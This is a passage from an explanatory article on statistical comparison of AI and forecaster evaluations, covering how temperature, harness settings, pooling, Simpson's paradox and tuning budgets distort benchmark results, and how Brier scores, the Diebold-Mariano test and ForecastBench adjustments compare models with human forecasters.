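Raising the effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points with the standard harness but only 0.2 with the adapter, where there is almost no room for improvement. The effect of one setting depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

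### What a lower temperature does to the noise

Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make results more repeatable. Miller advises against this unless they are studying the lower temperature itself, and gives two calculations for a true-or-false benchmark.

In the first, the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. These chances are the question means, and their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The average score is still 1/2, but the variance of the question means is 1/4, three times as large.

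The total variance of a single run is 1/4 at both temperatures. At temperature 1, it consists of 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between runs. Lowering the temperature to 0 turns all the variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce. With many runs per question, the evaluation at temperature 1 would therefore have about a third of the variance of the evaluation at temperature 0.

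In the second calculation, the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, with a mean of 2/3. Three quarters of them are above one half, so at temperature 0 the average score rises to 3/4. The variance of the question means grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

The model's score rose by 8.3 points without any change in the model. Suppose an evaluator enters this model twice, as A at temperature 0 and as B at temperature 1, on the same 1,000 questions. The paired standard error is about 1.7 points, so A would typically lead B by 8.3 points, or 4.9 standard errors. A paired test would almost certainly show a significant difference even though A and B are the same model.

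Wang measured a similar shift between the two kinds of noise in real models. In paired comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger than prediction noise at temperature 0.2 but smaller at 0.8, while the total stayed similar. Repeated runs are therefore more useful at 0.8, and anyone planning the number of runs needs variance estimates from the temperature that the evaluation will use. Wang adds that averaging and fixing the random seed don't change a method's mean score, whereas lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote can.

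### Confounding the setting with the method

If A and B ran under different settings, the gap between their scores includes the effect of the settings. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra when both use the standard harness, and the two are practically equal when both use the adapter. But comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter would make the newer model look almost 30 points worse.

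A mismatched comparison of this kind spread widely in September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had used the adapter, while Sol had used the standard harness. Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, so the gap between the models on that harness is about 55 points instead of 92.

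Here both numbers favour Astra, but confounding can also reverse a result. Suppose A and B have 100 runs each, divided unequally between a long and a short output limit:

| Output limit | A passes | B passes | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 64 of 80 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | B by 5 points |
| Short | 6 of 20 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | B by 5 points |
| Pooled | 70 of 100 (70%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | A by 25 points |

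This is Simpson's paradox, in which merging groups reverses a difference that holds within every group. The long limit raises either method's pass rate by 50 points. A had 80% of its runs under that limit and B had 20%, so pooling gives A an advantage of 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. After subtracting B's 5-point lead within each limit, A is ahead by 25 points in the pooled results.

Significance tests do not detect the error. An unpaired test on the pooled totals gives a p-value of about 0.0002 in A's favour, and adding runs in the same proportions would lower it further.

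Pairing by case alone does not help either. Suppose each method attempted each of 100 cases once. A had the long limit on cases 1–80 and the short limit on the rest, while B had the long limit only on cases 1–20. Joining the two files on the case identifier gives 100 complete pairs, but in 60 of them A had the long limit and B the short one. The mean paired difference is again 25 points in A's favour.

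The join has to match the case identifier and every setting not being compared. This keeps cases 1–20, which both methods attempted under the long limit, and cases 81–100, which both attempted under the short one. If each method's pass rates on these cases match its overall rates in the table, A passes 16 + 6 = 22 of the 40 and B passes 17 + 7 = 24. B again leads by 5 points, so the reversal is gone, and the difference no longer reflects the output limits. However, a lead of two cases out of 40 is weak evidence for B. The evaluator could recover the other 60 cases by running each method on them under the limit it missed.

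### An average for a mix that nobody uses

Even if both methods have the same number of runs under each setting, a pooled average may not match the performance anyone gets in practice. Averaging GPT-6.2 Astra's results under two settings, 100% and 70.3%, gives about 85%, but a developer building on the model will use one setting or the other.

In the reversal example, the two pooled figures describe different mixes of short and long output limits. A's 70% applies to someone who allows long outputs on four tasks out of five, and B's 45% to someone who allows them on one task out of five. These mixes come from how many runs the evaluator happened to make under each limit, so more runs under the short limit would lower a method's pooled score even if the method stayed the same.

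An average across settings is useful if its weights match how often each setting is used in practice. A company that answers 90% of its requests with a long limit and 10% with a short one could reasonably want a single average weighted 90 to 10.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose a change of settings reverses the sign of every A − B difference in the twelve-case example. A led by 0.83 points under the old settings, so B leads by 0.83 points under the new ones. If the analyst averages each case over both settings, all twelve differences become zero and the methods look identical, even though the choice between them depends on the settings.

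Real differences are rarely this symmetrical, but partial cancellation is plausible. Romanou and colleagues found that the worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or newlines lowered Claude's score more, by 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for GPT-5. Paraphrasing therefore shifts the comparison towards Claude, while padding shifts it slightly towards GPT-5. Prompt format can also have opposite effects on different models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without their usual chat format, but noted that some models without that training may do better without it.

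### One case counted several times

As with repeated runs under one setting, pooling also overstates the amount of evidence. Suppose that A and B attempt the twelve cases once more under S2, a shorter output limit. The table gives the paired differences, A − B, with the first run under S1 from the original example:

| Case | S1 | S2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 02 | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
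| 03 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 04 | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |
| 05 | +3 | +1 | +2.0 |
| 06 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 07 | −2 | −2 | −2.0 |
| 08 | +2 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 09 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |
| 11 | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | +0.83 | +0.17 | +0.50 |

Treating the 24 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.233 and a p-value of 0.043. But the two differences for a case tend to be similar, as on case 07, where B leads by 2 points under both limits. Averaging the two differences for each case and analyzing the twelve averages gives a standard error of 0.302 and a p-value of 0.13. Both analyses give an estimate of 0.50, but it looks significant only in the pooled one.

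Pooling understates the standard error by more as the number of settings grows. If a case's differences have a correlation of 0.5 across five temperatures, the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7, according to the formula for clusters.

### Analyzing each setting separately

The simplest sound approach is to run a separate paired analysis for each setting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* similarly plots a separate point for each reasoning level and connects each model's points with a line. Readers can then find the setting closest to their own use.

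In the twelve-case example, A leads by 0.83 points under S1 (p = 0.044) and by 0.17 under S2 (p = 0.55). To determine whether A's lead depends on the output limit, the analyst has to test the change in the lead directly. Finding significance under only one setting is not enough, because two nearly equal leads can have p-values on either side of the 5% threshold.

To do this, we subtract each case's S2 difference from its S1 difference. The twelve results have a mean of 0.67 and a standard error of 0.225, which gives a p-value of 0.013. In this made-up data, A's lead shrinks under the shorter limit. The test is fairly precise because it is paired by both case and method.

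Analyzing each setting separately increases the number of tests, so an evaluator who plans to highlight any setting with a significant result should use Holm's correction. Naming one setting as the main comparison before the runs begin avoids the need for the correction.

### Combining settings with fixed weights

If the evaluator needs one overall result, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Decide how much weight each setting gets, before seeing any scores. The weights should add up to 1.
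2. Calculate the paired difference for each case under each setting.
3. Combine each case's differences using the weights.
4. Analyze the combined differences, one per case, with a paired method.

Each setting has the same weight for both methods, so the overall difference lies between the smallest and largest differences within the settings, and Simpson's paradox cannot occur. Bootstrap resampling by case identifier works here too, as long as the program keeps each case's results from all settings together.

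The weights should reflect the intended use. Equal weights are suitable if no setting is more important than another. In the running example, they change the result considerably:

| Weight on S1 | Weight on S2 | Mean difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.366 | 0.044 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.351 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.302 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.17 | 0.271 | 0.55 |

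An analyst who chose the weights after seeing this table could make the result significant or not. Weighting each setting by its statistical precision is efficient if A's true lead is the same in every setting, but otherwise the result depends on which setting happened to be less noisy.

On a large benchmark, the evaluator can reduce the number of runs by drawing one setting at random for each case, with probabilities equal to the chosen weights, and running both methods under it. Each case then contributes one matched difference, and the ordinary paired analysis estimates the weighted average. This design estimates how the lead changes between settings less precisely than running every case under every setting.

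### Crossing methods with settings

In a crossed design, every method attempts every case under every setting. A statistical model can then separate the effects. For two methods, let d be the paired difference on case i under setting s:

d = δ + cᵢ + gₛ + e

Here δ is A's overall lead, cᵢ is how much the lead changes on that case, gₛ is how much it changes under that setting, and e is everything else. The general effect of the setting does not appear because, like the difficulty of the case, it cancels in the difference. With n cases and S settings,

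Var(mean difference) = σ_c²/n + σ_g²/S + σ_e²/(nS)

The middle term belongs in the formula only if the settings are a sample from a larger set to which the evaluator wants to generalize. For example, four prompts might represent all reasonable wordings. If only the tested settings matter, such as the two output limits that a company offers, the settings are fixed and the term disappears. Messing's model treats questions and prompts as random samples, but temperatures and models as fixed, because researchers usually choose those deliberately.

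When the middle term applies, adding cases does not reduce it. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 runs of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. After removing each harness's shared effect on all models, each model's score still varied across harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these shifts are independent, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. A comparison that uses one harness but is meant to generalize to others therefore has a standard error of at least about 5 points, even with unlimited tasks. With six harnesses, this minimum falls to about 2 points. The benchmark's published intervals, which cover only repeated runs of the same tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When Messing added the variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals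 overlapped for all 16.

The number of runs grows quickly under full crossing. Three temperatures, two output limits and four prompts make 24 combinations for every case and method. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot to find out which factors matter. In the paper's applications, one or two factors, often including the choice of grader, usually accounted for most of the variance, and temperature mattered much less. The full evaluation can then vary the important factors and hold the others fixed.

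### Should a good result hold across settings?

Results under one temperature or prompt may be a poor guide to results under others. Someone might therefore defend pooling, reasonably wanting a method that does not depend on one setting. Messing's simulations used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With 100 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals from a single grader and prompt covered the average over all graders and prompts reasonably well. With 2,000 comparisons, coverage fell to 78%, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for one configuration rather than around that average.

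Testing several settings can show whether a result holds across them, but pooling the runs hides this. A pooled lead of 5 points could come from a 5-point lead under every setting, or from a 20-point lead under one and a 10-point deficit under another. An evaluator who wants to claim that a result is robust should say in advance what would count against the claim, such as B leading by more than a point under any setting, and then report the paired difference and its interval for each setting. Two or three settings are a small sample, so the claim should extend only to settings like those tested.

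### May each method use its own best settings?

Identical settings can be unfair to one method. A 3,000-token limit may suit a model that answers briefly but cut off one that reasons at length. Models can also do best at different temperatures. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning settings such as temperature separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks.

Whether two methods should use the same settings depends on the question. A researcher testing whether a new training technique improves a model should keep the other settings the same. Someone choosing between two products wants to know how well each works when properly set up, so each method is a model together with its tuned settings. The results still form pairs by case, but the conclusion applies to the model and its settings together, not to the model alone.

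If an evaluator tries many settings on the benchmark and reports the best score, some of that score is luck. Eleven equally good temperatures, each with an independent standard error of 1.6 points, would produce a best score about 2.5 points above the true accuracy. If only A gets eleven tries, it gains about 2.5 points without being any more accurate. Messing describes the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch and published only the top scorer. Both methods should therefore get the same tuning budget, on cases that are not in the final comparison. The evaluator then fixes the settings, runs the benchmark and reports the settings with the scores. Both methods should also have the same grader and the same limits on cost or time that users would face.

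The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 fails under either approach, because the settings differed and Sol did not have its best ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations let Sol solve all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

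## Comparing forecasters on the same questions

In a forecasting benchmark, each case is a question about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by a certain date, and each answer is a probability. The methods can be language models, people or teams of either. The paired procedures still apply, but the differences between two forecasters' scores are often strongly skewed, and many questions depend on the same events.

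### Brier score differences

The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so a negative A − B difference favours A.

If A forecasts a and B forecasts b, the paired difference is (1 − a)² − (1 − b)² if the event happens and a² − b² if it doesn't. Unless the forecasts are equal, these two values have opposite signs, differ by 2|a − b|, and are usually unequal in size. If both forecasters think an event is likely, the more confident one gains a little when it happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. Likely events usually happen, so a set of such questions produces many small gains and a few large losses.

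A single question can dominate a comparison. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* reports that its author beat the crowd on most of the low-probability questions in one set but did badly on another question, which explained most of the variance in performance.

### Two tests with opposite verdicts

Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 90% of the time. A always forecasts 99% and B always forecasts 90%. In 100 questions, 90 of the events happen:

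| Outcome | Questions | A's score | B's score | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 90 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | −0.0099 |
| Event doesn't happen | 10 | 0.9801 | 0.8100 | +0.1701 |
| Mean | | 0.0981 | 0.0900 | +0.0081 |

B's mean score is better by 0.0081. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.054, so the standard error is 0.0054, t is 1.49 and the p-value is 0.14.

In the signed-rank test, the 90 small differences share rank 45.5 and the ten large ones share rank 95.5. The rank sum is 4,095 for A's wins and 955 for B's, compared with an expected 2,525 each under the null hypothesis. After the correction for ties, the standard deviation is 263, so z is 5.96 in A's favour and the p-value is below one in 100 million.

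With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, both tests would give highly significant results in opposite directions. The t-test would favor B (t = 4.7), and the signed-rank test would favor A (z of about 19). The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are symmetric under the null hypothesis, but these have a skewness of 2.7. Urbano measured lower skewness in at least 90% of the pairs of search systems he studied.

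The signed-rank test detects that A's forecast is closer to the outcome on nine questions out of ten, while the test on the mean compares the forecasters' overall squared error. Someone who sold insurance against these events not happening would pay out ten times what they collected if they based the price on A's 1% risk, but would charge the right price if they used B's forecasts.

The evidence for B is still weak after 100 questions. We would need about 350 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.0081, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

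### Why a proper scoring rule points to the mean

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe. For an event with true probability p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term, and the second is zero only if f equals p. In the example, the first term is 0.09 for both forecasters, and A's overconfidence adds (0.99 − 0.90)² = 0.0081.

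This property holds for the expected score, which the mean score estimates, but not for ranks or win counts. Any forecast above 90% beats B whenever the event happens, so a contest scored by wins would reward A for exaggerating. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* similarly warns about judging forecasters by their number of top-ten finishes.

Absolute error is not a proper score either. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) shows that its expected value is p + f(1 − 2p), where p is the event's true probability and f is the forecast. If p is above one half, this is lowest at f = 1, so absolute error rewards extreme forecasts. In the example, A's mean absolute error is 0.108 and B's is 0.18.

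The same authors introduced the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, which gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always forecasting 50%. The square root has to come after the averaging. The index calculated from the mean Brier scores is 70.0 for B and 68.7 for A. Calculating it for each question and then averaging gives 82.0 for B and 89.2 for A, which reverses the ranking, because the index on a single question is a rescaled absolute error.

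A milder version of this disagreement occurred in a spring 2026 tournament, in which the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 shared questions. For an event that happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. This rule is also strictly proper.

The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. On average, the bots were behind by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Assuming no ties, a sign test on the same results would give a p-value of about 0.01 in the professionals' favour, while the t-test on the mean gives a one-sided p-value of 0.247.

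### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists usually compare forecasts with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. A loss is any measure of how bad a forecast was, such as its Brier score. For each period t, the analyst calculates the loss difference

dₜ = loss of A − loss of B

and tests whether its mean is zero. This is the paired mean difference again. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic, meaning one whose standard error allows for correlation over time.

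Such correlation arises when forecasts overlap. If two forecasters predict every week what will happen over the next four weeks, one surprise affects four forecasts in a row. For T forecasts that each look h periods ahead, the statistic is

DM = mean of d/√((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/T)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the loss differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts made h or more periods apart do not overlap.

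Suppose there are 52 weekly forecasts with a four-week horizon, and the correlations between loss differences one, two and three weeks apart are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 because the forecast periods overlap. Accounting for these correlations multiplies the variance estimate used in the test by 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4, which doubles the standard error. A test statistic of 3.0 calculated without this correction would fall to 1.5.

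The original test rejects a true null hypothesis too often in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying the statistic by

√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)/T)

and comparing it with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. In the weekly example this factor is 0.93, which lowers the statistic to 1.40 and gives a p-value of 0.17. If h is 1, the corrected test is exactly the paired t-test.

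The test also fails when the estimated covariances are negative enough to make the sum under the square root negative, because the standard error is then undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently when forecasts are made several periods ahead and the sample is small. They consider variance estimators that are always positive as one remedy.

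Another problem arises if one forecaster's advantage changes over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that such changes inflate the variance estimate, so the standard test can miss real differences. An AI forecaster's advantage could easily change during a comparison. Metaculus, for example, let bot makers change models and prompts during its tournament.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, warns that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. Economists often hold out the latest part of a historical data set, fit two models to the rest, and use the test to compare the models' "forecasts" of the held-out part. Diebold argues that there are simpler and more convincing ways to compare models using the full sample. The test does suit probabilities that two AI systems submit before the events, but a win shows only that one set of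 forecasts was better, and the same model might not win under other settings.

### Questions about one event or one period

The Diebold-Mariano formula handles a single series with regular dates, but a forecasting benchmark usually has many questions at once, and some of their outcomes share a cause. An unexpected interest-rate cut could decide questions about mortgage rates, share prices and the exchange rate on the same day.

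Suppose the 100 questions in the A and B example came from 20 events, with five questions per event, and the five always resolved the same way. The means would not change, but there would be only 20 independent results, so the standard error would be √5 times as large and t would fall from 1.49 to 0.67.

The cluster bootstrap accounts for correlation between questions about the same event by drawing whole events instead of single questions. If a shock such as a war or a market crash can affect otherwise unrelated questions, it should draw dates instead. For overlapping forecasts, it should draw blocks of consecutive dates at least as long as the forecast horizon. If all the questions come from one period, resampling cannot show how the result would vary in another period.

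Grouping questions by event requires judgement, since no list defines which questions are related. Metaculus weighted some questions in its bot tournament to counteract possible correlation between their outcomes. Weighting limits how much one event can move the average, but the analyst still has to guess how strongly the questions are related.

Results from different pairs of forecasters can also depend on each other. Metaculus ran eight language models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and higher effort did better in all eight pairs. A sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004, but Metaculus cautions that the comparisons are not fully independent because they use the same questions. A few surprising outcomes could shift the results of several pairs in the same direction.

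### How ForecastBench compares models with people

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 200 questions from a set of 1,000 and made a paired comparison of forecasts on them from superforecasters, the general public and language models. An early leaderboard presented at a conference (ForecastBench, 2025) gave each entry a confidence interval and a p-value for its pairwise comparison with the leader.

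The benchmark now issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The overall score gives the two kinds equal weight.

The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so newer models have answered different questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported bootstrap tests comparing AI systems with superforecasters. The one-sided p-values for the null hypothesis of equal accuracy were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute concluded that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

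### Adjusting for difficulty

Raw Brier scores on different questions are not comparable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, recalculates ForecastBench's market scores from its public data. The superforecasters had a mean Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions. The market price scored worse on those same questions, at 0.100, but scored 0.077 across 3,175 market questions, mostly from later rounds.

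ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two methods. For a market question, the benchmark takes the market's own Brier score as the difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's, so the adjusted score is a paired difference between the two.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a two-way fixed-effects model:

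score = forecaster effect + question effect + remainder

This statistical model can compare forecasters who share no questions. Suppose superforecasters beat model M by 0.02 on one set of questions, and a newer model beats M by 0.03 on another. The newer model's estimated lead over the superforecasters is 0.01. Errors in both comparisons affect this estimate.

On 11 August 2026, the market scores on the leaderboard that allows tools and other enhancements were:

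| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price shown to forecasters | +0.0076 | | 70.9 |

The last row scores worse than the market because forecasters see a price that is ten days old. Dominus calculated the intervals by resampling questions, and they imply standard errors of about 0.0089 for Cassi AI and 0.0086 for the superforecasters. Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so there is no covariance to reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is √(0.0089² + 0.0086²), or about 0.012. Cassi's lead of 0.0047 is less than half that standard error.

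Both entries beat the market at the 5% level when each was tested alone, but Dominus tested 527 entries. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5%, none beat the market and 442 did worse.

Index values from different dates are not comparable. The benchmark adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted scores before converting them to the index, and this average changes as questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly gave the superforecasters' market index as 80.3 in April 2026, against 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen 4.7 points, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024.

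### What the adjustment assumes

The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the reference is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67. A forecaster with harder questions therefore tends to get a better adjusted score without being more skilled. The effect on the human comparison seems small, since correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

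The market also has to forecast equally well in every period. If prediction markets became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, a lead of 0.017 over the market in 2024 would show less skill than the same lead in 2026. The fixed-effects model similarly assumes that the language models that link different rounds forecast equally well in each round. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, so ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once a year has passed since the end of its training data.

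Atanasov (2023) describes more flexible adjustments, ranging from simple standardized scores to item response theory (IRT), a method developed for educational tests. *An IRT forecasting model* applies this theory to forecasts and estimates each question's difficulty and its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good forecasters from poor ones. Such a model does not assume that the same gap in skill produces the same gap in scores on every question, but it has more quantities to estimate.

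No adjustment can recover what people would forecast today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. In July, the institute announced a new superforecaster round for the autumn. Sampling error is also a problem, because the human scores come from a single date and their intervals leave out variation between periods. The 521 resolved dataset results also come from at most 110 questions, each forecast for several dates.

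Two forecasters that answer the same questions can be compared without adjusting for question difficulty, because each question's difficulty cancels in the paired difference. ForecastBench allows this kind of comparison by running its own baseline models both with and without the market price in the prompt. Dominus found that showing the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, with a median gain of 15.7 index points.

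Metaculus compares people and bots in the same way, on questions that both answer in the same season. Its latest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), found that the professionals led the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935). The bots' improvement of 0.99 points since spring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).
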